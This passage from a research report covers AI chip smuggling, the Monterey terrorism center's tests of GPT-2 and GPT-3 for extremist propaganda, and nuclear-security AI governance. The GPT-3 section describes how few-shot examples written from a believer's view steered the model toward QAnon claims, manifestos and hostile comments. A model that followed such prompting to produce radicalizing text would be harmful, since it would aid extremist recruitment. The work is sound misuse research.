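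The shipments C4ADS traced are a small part of the suspected trade. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. C4ADS's 50 shipments come to about 0.5% of that amount. The indictment alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers the front company ordered for the defendants went there. One defendant, a former executive named Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the case does not name Supermicro itself, according to Fortune (2026).

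*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) used a different method to estimate the total number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. It drew on news reports and 132 online listings for controlled chips, and extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model. The estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

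*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, extended this approach. It estimated that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers combined two estimates, one based on alleged diversions outside China and the other on the number and size of sellers inside it. For the first, they had to guess what share of smuggling the public knows about. Their guess ranged from 10% to 80%, which accounts for much of the uncertainty in the final estimate.

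Epoch AI also drew on an August 2024 New York Times article about Chinese chip sellers, apparently the one C4ADS had supported. But it used the newspaper's information about the number of sellers and the size of their orders, not C4ADS's procurement documents. Neither Epoch AI nor Grunewald and Fist used the pilot's network method or models.

Grunewald and Fist doubt that outside investigators can collect enough detailed evidence. Open-source researchers traced Western chips in Russian weapons partly because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the hardware. Nobody in China has a comparable reason to help, and people who did could face retaliation. Outside groups also lack access to private business records. Grunewald and Fist therefore propose that companies notify the US government whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owners, and that software let owners prove a chip is not in China.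 If each owner reports sales honestly, the notifications would give officials a record of ownership that doesn't depend on customs forms, which smugglers can falsify.

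## Tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the terrorism research center at Monterey

The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) is at the same Monterey graduate school as CNS. It is not a nonproliferation center, but it drew on the same students. In 2019, a small group at CTEC was already testing a language model in partnership with its developer. CTEC therefore reached AI policy much sooner than C4ADS, which was investigating AI chips by 2024.

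The center's predecessor, MonTREP, employed professors and graduate students from the Middlebury Institute's degree program in nonproliferation and terrorism studies. In the fall of 2018 the institute relaunched the center under Jason Blazakis, who had run the State Department office for counterterrorism finance and designations. The institute announced three areas of research, none of which was AI: the financing of terrorism, extremist messaging online, and special operations forces.

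Alex Newhouse made up most of the technical staff. He joined as a data analyst in January 2019, a month after finishing his Monterey degree, and also worked at Sony for the next year. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in political science and English literature, and a master's in analytics that he did not complete until 2021. His main co-author, Kris McGuffie, had also majored in English, according to The Middlebury Campus' *Middlebury alums talk online extremism* (2020).

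### How OpenAI came to need a terrorism center

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore continue almost any passage. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the rest in stages over nine months, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, so that researchers could study the risks between releases. The approach was contentious, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended it four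 years later.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August 2019, named four outside research partners. Cornell University would study how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, the University of Oregon would study bias, the University of Texas at Austin would study detection, and CTEC would explore how terrorists and extremists might misuse the model. The partners analyzed the full version before its public release, under a non-commercial agreement that OpenAI negotiated at length with each of them.

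Neither OpenAI nor CTEC says who approached whom, but Solaiman and colleagues explain why OpenAI wanted help. They write that tracking the most capable attackers, such as state-sponsored groups, takes specialized knowledge, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them. They cite the work with CTEC and Cornell as examples of how the company supported defenses instead.

### Four versions of GPT-2

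Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie wanted to know whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They collected texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism) and fine-tuned, or further trained, a copy of the model on each collection, much as Gastelum and Shead had retrained an image network on cooling towers. The three researchers then checked whether each copy's output stayed close to the ideology of its source texts.

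No accepted measure of ideology existed, so they used vocabulary as a stand-in. One of their tools was a standard score for how distinctive a word is, which in its usual form is:

- score = frequency of the word in one set of texts × log(number of sets ÷ number of sets that contain the word)

A word that appears in every set scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The highest-scoring words in each copy's output matched its ideology, while the original GPT-2 produced a mixture of topics.

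They also used software that groups texts by the words they share, and reported clear clusters. But one of the lists of topic words in their paper consists mostly of everyday words such as "say", "time" and "make", and another puts "anarchist" together with "european" and "nation". The lists therefore separate the Marxist and jihadist texts better than the other two.

Matching vocabulary is also a fairly easy test to pass, since fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the words of its source texts. In one case the right-wing copy of the model produced several lines attacking Christianity before returning to its usual theme. The researchers traced this to a manifesto whose writer had set out his opponents' arguments to refute them.

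### Detecting the output

CTEC also tested whether Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, could recognize the fine-tuned text as machine-written. Grover caught a much smaller share of the output after fine-tuning, but still labelled almost all human writing correctly. The researchers argued that it could still be useful, because if it flagged just 1% or 2% of the texts from one account or network, experts could reasonably suspect that a language model was being used.

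That argument depends on how rarely the detector flags human writing by mistake. Consider accounts that have each posted 1,000 texts:

- all machine-written, 2% flagged: 20 flags
- all human-written, 0.1% wrongly flagged: 1 flag
- all human-written, 2% wrongly flagged: 20 flags

An accuracy of "near-100%" on human text could describe either of the last two accounts, and in the second case the flags would be uninformative. CTEC acknowledged that its sample was small. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* human texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (at 95% confidence), so ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 texts without an error. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would likely need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

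### What OpenAI took from the tests

OpenAI featured CTEC's results prominently. Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie are listed 12th to 14th among the release report's 15 authors, who are ordered by contribution. The report summarizes their work in its section on misuse and includes their paper as an appendix. The second of five findings in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI's announcement of the full model, is CTEC's demonstration that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. The announcement also repeats the claim about reasonable suspicion without mentioning the small sample.

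According to OpenAI's Solaiman and colleagues, CTEC confirmed that fine-tuning GPT-2 on narrower datasets tends to make its text seem more human. This result has little published support. CTEC's appendix lists a survey of experts and ordinary readers only as a plan.

It is harder to show that the tests affected OpenAI's decision. In August the company said a partner's findings could change its plan to release the full model, but it went ahead. It cited Cornell's survey as a reason, because readers had given the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI did not say that CTEC's results, which pointed toward greater risk, had influenced its decision. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse and noted that determined people could build a similar model themselves.

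CTEC had a possible conflict of interest, as does any tester who depends on a developer for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, partly because testers might seem afraid of losing it if they publish unflattering results. CTEC's main finding about GPT-2 was unflattering, so there is no obvious sign that dependence on the developer softened it.

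### GPT-3 needed only a prompt

In 2020 CTEC tested GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through OpenAI's academic access program. The researchers sent text to GPT-3 and received its replies through an online interface (an API), without having a copy of the model. Newhouse wrote on Twitter that the experiments had taken "the last few months", according to Gizmodo Australia.

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, found that GPT-3 was much easier to misuse than GPT-2. They had needed to train GPT-2 for 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer to imitate extremist manifestos, and the resulting model could write little else. GPT-3 could follow a pattern from a few examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), with no further training or programming.

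The researchers first asked GPT-3 factual questions about extremist groups and conspiracy theories, without giving it examples. Its answers were mostly neutral, and the researchers judged them generally correct but did not score them systematically. GPT-3 appears to have invented at least one detail, that the commander of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, sat in the Russian parliament.

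The clearest experiment concerned QAnon, a conspiracy theory built on anonymous posts by someone who claimed inside knowledge of the Trump administration. When McGuffie and Newhouse asked GPT-3 whether the poster was a military intelligence official, it replied that there was no evidence for it. They then added three question-and-answer pairs, written from a believer's point of view, before the same question, and the model answered yes. Its other answers shifted in the same direction. Because the questions stayed the same, the examples probably caused the change.

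In further tests, GPT-3 continued discussions from an extremist forum in several voices, wrote manifestos in different styles, and produced hostile comments in Russian from English instructions, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English. The paper compares such output with four features that earlier research had linked to radicalization: a strong group identity, the appearance of a large movement, anonymity, and steady repetition of narratives that influence feelings and behavior. It concludes that extremists could use such a model to fill forums with convincing text and attract recruits.

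### What the GPT-3 tests could not measure

The printed evidence is seven numbered samples and one set of follow-up questions. To avoid picking unusually good results, McGuffie and Newhouse used only the first or second attempt at each prompt. This is sensible but still allows some selection. If a model succeeds half the time and the researcher keeps the better of two attempts, it will appear to succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²). McGuffie and Newhouse don't report how many prompts they tried or how many failed, and nobody rated the output without knowing where it came from.

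The larger gap is that no readers took part. The executive summary lists the output's "efficacy" in contributing to radicalization as one of the things tested, but the researchers judged this themselves by comparing the text with the four features. They recommend a survey of how believable and effective such text is, much like the one CTEC had planned in 2019. Cornell's team had asked 200 people per model about the credibility of GPT-2's news stories, although finding a story credible is very different from joining a violent movement. McGuffie and Newhouse acknowledge that research on online radicalization relies largely on case studies. They also suggest that extremists' distrust of outsiders might make them wary of machine-written text.

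McGuffie and Newhouse predict that, without safeguards, successful use by extremists is "likely". Their experiments support only the narrower claim that someone with no technical training could get consistent extremist text from GPT-3 with very little effort. That still mattered, because in 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had been somewhat reassured that people who discussed misusing GPT-2 online understood the technology poorly. By 2020 such people needed only access to a hosted model. McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's precautions were strong, though they describe no test of them, and worried more about unregulated copies.

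The paper recommends consistent safeguards from developers, tools to detect machine-written text, and public education. Phillips reports in a CTEC news post that Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory soon cited the paper in The Atlantic as an example of the potential for abuse.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now obsolete. As of 2026, developers commonly test models with both large automated sets of prompts and human specialists. Outside groups still contribute, and an Anthropic spokesperson told The Daily Signal that they help with the company's efforts to prevent incitement to violence and terrorism.

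### Why CTEC reached AI policy sooner

CTEC became OpenAI's partner within about a year of its relaunch, whereas CNS's main work on AI governance dates from 2025 and 2026. The CNS analysts who searched for North Korean missile sites used machine learning as a tool for studying missiles. CTEC studied extremist messaging, and because GPT-2 was a new way of producing it, CTEC investigated the model itself. Its findings were directly relevant to a decision OpenAI had to make.

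The work was also easier to start. Extremist texts were plentiful, whereas a shortage of examples hampers searches for secret weapons sites. CTEC could test the model directly and see the result within a day, while an analyst who identifies a suspected enrichment plant may wait years for confirmation. OpenAI was also looking for outside experts in 2019, so CTEC did not have to persuade a developer that its knowledge was relevant.

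### Later work and links with CNS

CTEC worked increasingly with technology companies on extremism rather than becoming an AI governance center. It helped Spectrum Labs, a San Francisco startup, improve its AI detection of coded hateful language in Portuguese and Spanish. Newhouse lists two grants from the Department of Homeland Security, totaling $1.33 million, for preventing terrorism and targeted violence. He became deputy director in 2021, and from June 2023 to August 2024 he led research on how AI and other new technologies affect extremism.

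He is now a doctoral candidate at the University of Colorado Boulder, where he studies, among other things, political behavior in large language models, and he remains a non-resident fellow at the Monterey school. McGuffie's later articles are about content moderation, according to *Author archive for Kris McGuffie*, a list from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology.

CTEC was still active in 2026 under Blazakis. It now describes its subjects as extremism, transnational threats, and "trust and safety", meaning the protection of users on online platforms. The recent papers it features are about terrorist finance, illegal arms markets and counterterrorism in Iraq and Afghanistan, not language models. It relies on Monterey students as research assistants, so the end of the residential degrees in 2027 could affect it. CNS will continue, but it is unclear whether CTEC will.

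CTEC's AI work appears to have had little connection to CNS. Newhouse was an undergraduate research assistant at CNS from February to May 2016, but his résumé lists only "various research and analysis projects" there. He and McGuffie also took the degree from which CNS drew many of its students. But no CNS analyst co-wrote either study, and the main tools came from OpenAI, the Allen Institute and Microsoft, whose cloud service was used for the GPT-2 training. Ian Stewart and Yanliang Pan, who later worked on AI governance at CNS, had no documented part in the tests.

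## The James Martin Center's AI governance work in 2025 and 2026

Unlike CTEC, the James Martin Center (CNS) came to AI policy by asking whether AI would make the weapons its analysts already studied easier to build, hide or find. An early result was *Unleashing AI for Peace* (2025), a magazine article by Daihan Cheng and Yanliang Pan, published by the Arms Control Association.

Pan and Cheng want a governance framework that treats the AI industry's effect on international security as a global externality. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. In the usual economic reasoning, a company releases a product when

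- revenue > the company's own costs

but the release is good for everyone only when

- total benefits > the company's own costs + expected harm to others

Regulators can measure smoke and tax it, but nobody has comparable figures for the risk that a language model helps someone build a weapon. The concept of an externality therefore explains why companies take too little care, but not how much care would be enough. Pan and Cheng also think language models could reduce weapons risks.

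### A race between hiding and finding

David Allison, a political scientist at Yale, and Stephen Herzog, who worked at both CNS and ETH Zurich, took a more pessimistic view later that year. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a race between technologies that help a state build weapons in secret and technologies that expose it. The first group includes 3D printing, simulation software and language models that could stand in for scarce experts. The second includes satellites, seismic sensors and the analysis of trade data.

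They expect the two groups to improve at different rates. AI companies make their models better at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for it, and the same skills apply to the shape of an explosive charge or the layout of a centrifuge plant. Detection tools have few buyers, and governments tend to improve them only after a failure. For example, after it emerged in 1991 that inspectors had largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA gained broader inspection rights in countries that accept an agreement called the Additional Protocol. Agencies may also take years to validate and adopt a promising algorithm.

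The balance matters because it affects what a government decides to do. One that fears exposure may "hedge", building up legal civilian technology and putting off the decision to make a bomb. If detection weakens, it may hide a weapons program instead, and if it expects to be caught anyway, it may sprint openly for a weapon. Allison and Herzog represent the balance with a simple index:

- relative advantage = P − D

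P is the ability to evade detection and D is the ability to detect. They set P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30. A positive index would mean that a secret program is more likely to succeed. D rises in steps, while P follows a logistic curve, which climbs almost exponentially at first and then levels off.

An invented growth rate shows how this works. Suppose that P has a ceiling of 100 and that, after *t* years,

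- P = 100 ÷ (1 + 4e^(−0.4t))

P would then pass 50 after about three and a half years. If a scandal in the third year led governments to raise D from 50 to 70, P would still pass D at about five and a half years, only two years later. Halving the growth rate would double both times. But if P had a ceiling of 45, it would never pass D, even if detection stayed at 50.

Allison and Herzog's scenarios range from "Limited AI", where progress levels off, to "Transformative AI", where it removes important obstacles to building a bomb. They conclude that detection may no longer be enough, and that governments may also have to regulate the enabling technologies. The argument depends heavily on quantities nobody can measure. P and D have no units, and the initial 30-point gap only represents a consensus in earlier research that detection is ahead. Allison and Herzog acknowledge this and call the index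 a heuristic, not a prediction.

It is also uncertain how much expertise alone would help. A state still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that make them are large. Allison and Herzog note that inspectors have long concentrated on these plants because a weapon's final assembly can take place in a small laboratory. Advice from a language model would help with final assembly, which was already hard to detect. AI and 3D printing would threaten detection more if they also made the plants smaller, as Allison and Herzog fear.

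They discuss an opposing argument by another scholar, Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programs, as they often did with earlier hardware. They reply that general-purpose AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists formed the core of the military's drone operations. This is a fair answer about staff, but it does not address the problem of obtaining materials.

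The Society for Risk Analysis gave Herzog's work on AI and proliferation a best-paper award for 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. In 2026 the center devoted a special issue of its refereed journal, The Nonproliferation Review, to AI and weapons of mass destruction. Herzog contributed an essay on a "process-based approach" to restraint, and Pan contributed the article on machine learning in open-source monitoring. Allison wrote about combining AI with nuclear weapons, and three other scholars wrote about nuclear terrorism. The issue gave a small field a place to publish, but acceptance in the center's own journal is weaker evidence of outside approval than the award.

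*Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2026) is a guide for diplomats on how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. Natasha Bajema is at CNS, and Mara Zarka is at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

### Two days at Asilomar

On April 8 and 9, 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) brought more than 100 people to the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove for a conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction. CNS chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The "Asilomar AI Principles" came from a different meeting there in 2017. According to the center's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), the participants came from AI companies, US national laboratories, foreign ministries, universities and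 research groups. George C. Lee II, a Middlebury graduate, paid for the event, and George Lee of Goldman Sachs, presumably the same person, spoke at it.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) conference program, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists 42 speakers and moderators, 14 of them under CNS. Only two worked for companies that build the most advanced AI models: Richard Johnson of OpenAI, a former Pentagon official, and Paige Kunkle of Google DeepMind. Others from both companies may have been in the audience.

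In the closing session, Herzog was to present proposals for governing AI in the nuclear domain, and Allison Berke, who directs the center's work on chemical and biological weapons, was to present proposals for biology. Pan was to identify gaps in knowledge and priorities for research. Two speakers from outside the staff covered guiding principles. Zoe Gastelum, who had trained neural networks at Sandia to recognize cooling towers, covered past principles, and the consultant Douglas Shaw covered future ones.

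Members of the open-source team had smaller roles. Jeffrey Lewis joined a roundtable with Lee and Will Marshall, the head of Planet, whose satellite images Lewis's team had used for years. Sam Lair joined a discussion of AI tools for forecasting proliferation, where another speaker covered the Nuclear Threat Initiative's plan for a "real-time risk observatory". Ian Stewart, who had built the text-sorting platform at King's College London, sat with Kunkle and a Swiss diplomat on a panel about reducing risks. Pan and a colleague, Qiqi Chen, demonstrated a simulation of negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

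This is good evidence that the center's monitoring specialists and its AI governance writers were in contact. But a program shows only what the organizers planned, not what people said, who persuaded whom, or who did the drafting afterwards. A photograph in the magazine Arms Control Today confirms that all six people scheduled for the closing session were there. The best evidence of who drafted the principles is their byline, which lists Berke, Herzog, Pan, Shaw and the center's founder, William Potter, but not Lewis, Lair, Stewart or Gastelum. Of the five people listed, Pan has the clearest record of writing about open-source monitoring.

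### The seven principles

The five published their text in June as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Acting as the conference's secretariat, they adopted it based on the discussions. No participants signed it, so it doesn't show what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any government would accept. Anyone who wanted to check compliance would have to devise their own tests, because the text has no deadlines, numerical limits or inspectors.

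"AI must protect human survival" comes first. AI systems must strengthen the barriers against the use of nuclear and biological weapons and never erode them. This applies to everyone who deploys AI in these fields, though the text names no particular company or state. Developers could test part of it by giving two groups of people a harmless task that resembles weapons work and letting only one group use the model:

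- added ability = success rate with the model − success rate without it

The word "never" makes it hard to choose a pass mark, because any program that teaches chemistry well will lower some barrier slightly.

The second principle, on human control of nuclear weapons, is mainly for nuclear-armed states. Under it, AI must not start, authorize or otherwise cause the use of a nuclear weapon, and people must be able to override its advice even when time is short. Civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the data and logic of any AI that supports such decisions. States should introduce new surveillance and command systems only after showing that they reduce the risk of nuclear use.

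A government could audit its own systems, but rivals could hardly confirm the result. Herbert Lin, who spoke at the conference, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that agreements to limit AI in this area are unlikely because verifying them would be daunting even with very intrusive inspections. It is also difficult to show that a new system reduces the risk of nuclear use, because nuclear crises are too rare to measure a small change in that risk. The evidence would have to come from exercises and simulations.

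Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The demands for audits and for proof of lower risk go further than that agreement.

The third principle is that AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability. Under it, governments and researchers should make nuclear and biological research safer and reduce the risk that AI leads to escalation or miscalculation. One recommended tool is behavioral arms control, which limits what states do rather than how many weapons they own. The principle is too broad to check as a whole, but individual commitments are easier to check. Herzog has separately proposed a six-month pilot in which the United States and China would test whether AI can help protect civilian nuclear material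 from theft, sabotage and terrorism. Outsiders could at least see whether the pilot took place and what the two governments published about it.

Under the fourth principle, AI developers should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these make weapons easier or more tempting to acquire, and support stronger oversight as risks grow. This is the easiest of the seven principles to check, because an outsider can compare the date of a published assessment with the date of the release. Judging the quality of the assessment is harder, and the principle doesn't specify what result should stop a release. Some developers were already doing part of this. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, point out that Anthropic announced restrictions on its Claude Mythos Preview model on April 7, the day before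 the conference opened.

The fifth principle comes closest to the center's own open-source work. It requires anyone who uses AI for monitoring or verification, such as the IAEA or an outside research group, to follow existing standards for explaining results, recording where data came from and holding people accountable. A reviewer could ask for a detector's error rates on sites it had not trained on, and for the name of the person who made the final judgment. Under this principle, a user of Gastelum and Shead's networks should disclose how often the networks' "not operating" classifications were wrong.

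The same principle requires users to protect their models, so that proliferators cannot learn to evade them. This partly conflicts with openness. If a group publishes its detector, other analysts can find its mistakes, but a government with something to hide can also test camouflage against it. One compromise would be to let trusted reviewers test the detector and publish only the error rates.

The sixth principle, inclusion, is that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, and that states that restrict dangerous capabilities should also work to reduce the reasons other states want them. The conference itself did not do well on the simplest measure of inclusion, which is who takes part. Its program lists nobody from an institution in China, Russia or India. In a session called "International Perspectives", the speakers on South Asia, China, and Europe and Russia all came from American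 institutions. The organizers recognize the problem, and have since written that a process shaped mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy.

Under the seventh principle, developers and governments should prevent people from using AI to make realistic fakes about nuclear and biological weapons, and operators should make their facilities more resistant to AI-assisted physical attacks and hacking. Testers could try to make such fakes or, with permission, to break into a plant's computers. They would need to distinguish deception from legitimate uses, such as the artificial satellite pictures of nuclear plants that Hoster and colleagues made for a monitoring exercise.

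### Support from governments and companies

The organizers' clearest claim of support is in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026), which reports that "several leading AI companies" and multiple states have endorsed the need for an ongoing Asilomar process. The article doesn't name the companies or states, and agreeing that the meetings should continue is a much smaller step than adopting the seven principles. Neither the article nor the center's list of its AI work mentions a government or company that has adopted the principles or changed a practice because of them.

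The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, whose directors spoke at the first conference, will help CNS organize a second, planned for April 2027. Their decision suggests that they thought the process worthwhile, but both were already working on security. Shaw and colleagues say the process must now reach companies and researchers who don't see these weapons as their responsibility.

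Diplomats have made uneven progress on the same subjects. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control in December 2025. But at the 2026 NPT review conference, negotiators cut the language on AI from the draft outcome document, and the conference failed to agree on any outcome document. The draft dates from May, before the principles came out, so the negotiators were not rejecting the principles. Shaw and colleagues see the failure as a reason to work outside such conferences, because a single government can block a decision there.

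### Whether nuclear experience applies to AI

Many writers on AI governance draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so explicitly. One popular proposal is an "IAEA for AI", an international agency that would inspect AI developers. Ian Stewart was skeptical of the idea as early as June 2023, when he published *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

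One obvious difference is in what inspectors can count. At a nuclear plant, IAEA inspectors compare the operator's records with measurements of the material:

- material unaccounted for = (starting stock + receipts) − (shipments + final stock)

The sum no longer comes out near zero if someone removes enough plutonium, but copying an AI model doesn't change the sum because the original stays where it was. The method would work better for AI chips, though counting them doesn't show how their owner is using them.

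Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda made a more general objection in Foreign Affairs in September 2026. In the passage quoted in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026*, they say that the people who built the nuclear order had little precedent to follow and began with the bomb as it was, often out of fear of its consequences, then worked out how to control it. They say AI industry leaders do the reverse, starting with nuclear treaties and agencies and then looking for a way to make AI fit. LaRoche and Panda think this hides both the weaknesses of the nuclear institutions and what makes AI unusually dangerous.

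New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, which supports the point about weak institutions. According to the notes to their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda also argue that domestic AI governance is more urgent than international frameworks. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

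People who defend applying nuclear history to AI usually say it can be useful if its lessons are chosen carefully. NTI's *Artificial Intelligence* describes eight decades of managing nuclear risks as a source of potential lessons and calls it essential to understand where the parallels break down. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* notes that both fields face the problem of technology with civilian and military uses, and calls for nuclear policy experts to help shape AI's future. The advice to choose carefully is reasonable but doesn't help much in deciding which lessons to keep.

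A better reply is that most of CNS's AI work doesn't depend on the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog ask how AI might help a state hide a nuclear program, and the second and fifth principles are about nuclear command and weapons monitoring. Knowledge of nuclear weapons is directly relevant to these subjects. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that cooperative agreements on AI may have more potential in the nuclear domain than elsewhere.

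Shaw and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that AI fits poorly with treaties that limit things states can define and monitor, and that restraint is harder when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Their answer is "anticipatory arms control", which means seeking restraint before a technology has become a weapon or spread too widely to limit.

The reply is less convincing for the parts of the Asilomar process that address AI companies in general. The fourth principle calls for companies' legal and financial obligations to reflect the "overriding priority" of preventing extinction risks, which goes well beyond expertise in nuclear weapons. Shaw and colleagues also take inspiration from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed nuclear dangers during the Cold War. That is close to what LaRoche and Panda criticize, because the organizers chose a type of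 institution before deciding which AI capabilities it should restrict. Herzog and colleagues would presumably answer that the forum exists to make that decision, since they want developers and outside experts to determine together which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The principles don't yet list those capabilities.

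## A nuclear imagery analyst's study of AI data centers

Christina Krawec, who wrote the guide to reading China's CFR-600 reactor site from satellite images, has also used the methods of nuclear monitoring to study AI data centers. The main result is *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington research group that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945. Krawec defines hyperscale data centers as those with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

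*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already proposed using satellite and infrared images to find undeclared data centers, noting that the IAEA routinely uses images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. Epoch AI was already tracking American sites, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis was selling a similar service to companies. But SemiAnalysis keeps its model private, and Krawec says Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. She set out to explain how to read them and where they stop being useful.

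### What a data center looks like from above

Krawec begins by listing what an analyst should expect to see, as she did with the reactor. She uses electro-optical images, and most of the features below are visible at a resolution of 50 centimeters or finer.

| Feature | Usual appearance | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Main data hall | Largest building on the site, often with a flat, pale roof | A warehouse can look the same, but has only trucks and loading areas around it |
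| Substation | Open concrete lot with steel frames and box-shaped transformers | It may be indoors, especially in hot countries, or may serve a neighbor |
| Main generators | Large units in rows, often gas turbines with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be somewhere else |
| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in rows close to the hall, without fans | They resemble chillers if the image is too coarse to show fans |
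| Cooling towers | Rectangular clusters with large round fans on top | Air-cooled sites don't need them |
| Chillers | Boxes, sometimes with a grid of small fans | Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors |

Fans matter because they separate cooling equipment from generators, and they also set the resolution an analyst has to pay for:

- pixels across an object = width of the object ÷ width of one pixel

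In an image with 50-centimeter pixels, a cooling tower fan three meters wide spans six pixels, enough to look round, while a chiller fan one meter wide spans only two. Krawec finds that these smaller fans generally become distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimeters. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, which are too coarse to show fans, but a hall 200 meters long still spans 20 pixels, enough to follow the early stages of construction.

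None of these features is conclusive alone. A big white roof could belong to almost any business, and an analyst recognizes a data hall largely by the power and cooling equipment around it. Krawec calls the patterns guidelines, not rules, because designs vary between companies and countries. For example, some Amazon data centers may show no clear cooling equipment.

Krawec drew the patterns mainly from sites in the United States run by leading AI developers, with some examples from countries such as Malaysia and China. Yet she recommends that policymakers use satellite images to watch less transparent countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where the list is least tested. She recognizes this problem and suggests further research comparing the designs of different companies and countries.

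### Khazna's construction site at Ajman

In October 2024 Khazna, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, announced that it would build the region's biggest data center in Ajman, UAE. It was to have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, for a total of 100 megawatts, on 100,000 square meters. Krawec compared the company's announcements with free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

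The first image is from May 3, 2024, five months before the announcement. It shows two fenced construction yards, some equipment and white storage units near an existing power station. Nothing in it specifically suggests a data center, so an analyst who came across the site then would have had little reason to examine it further.

On October 15, Khazna said the project had "broken ground". A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line inside it. A sharper image from November 16 shows that the line is the start of a paved road.

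On April 21, 2025, Khazna said in a press release that the "steel structures" were complete. Krawec's main evidence against this is an image from April 3, when the foundations were unfinished and the eastern part of the site was still largely bare ground. The later images are more convincing, because that one was taken 18 days before the press release. On May 28 and June 10, builders were still covering a dark base layer with something paler, probably concrete slabs. The metal frame was only nearing completion on August 22, four months after the press release, and the eastern end still had none.

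Krawec allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company might, for instance, have been counting steel that was ready at a factory but not yet standing, and an image showing no frame wouldn't rule that out.

Khazna's opening date moved as well. In October 2024 the company said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. Krawec treats these as the same deadline, but 15 months from the announcement is January 2026, so Khazna either expected to open the site before finishing it or was counting from an earlier start. The third-quarter date looks unrealistic in any case. A Sentinel-2 image from November 13, 2025, when the site should already have been running, shows the roof well advanced.

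In April 2025 Khazna gave December 2026 as the date for an "initial project phase". Krawec considers this much more realistic, since data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning:

- 18 months from October 2024 = April 2026
- 30 months from October 2024 = April 2027

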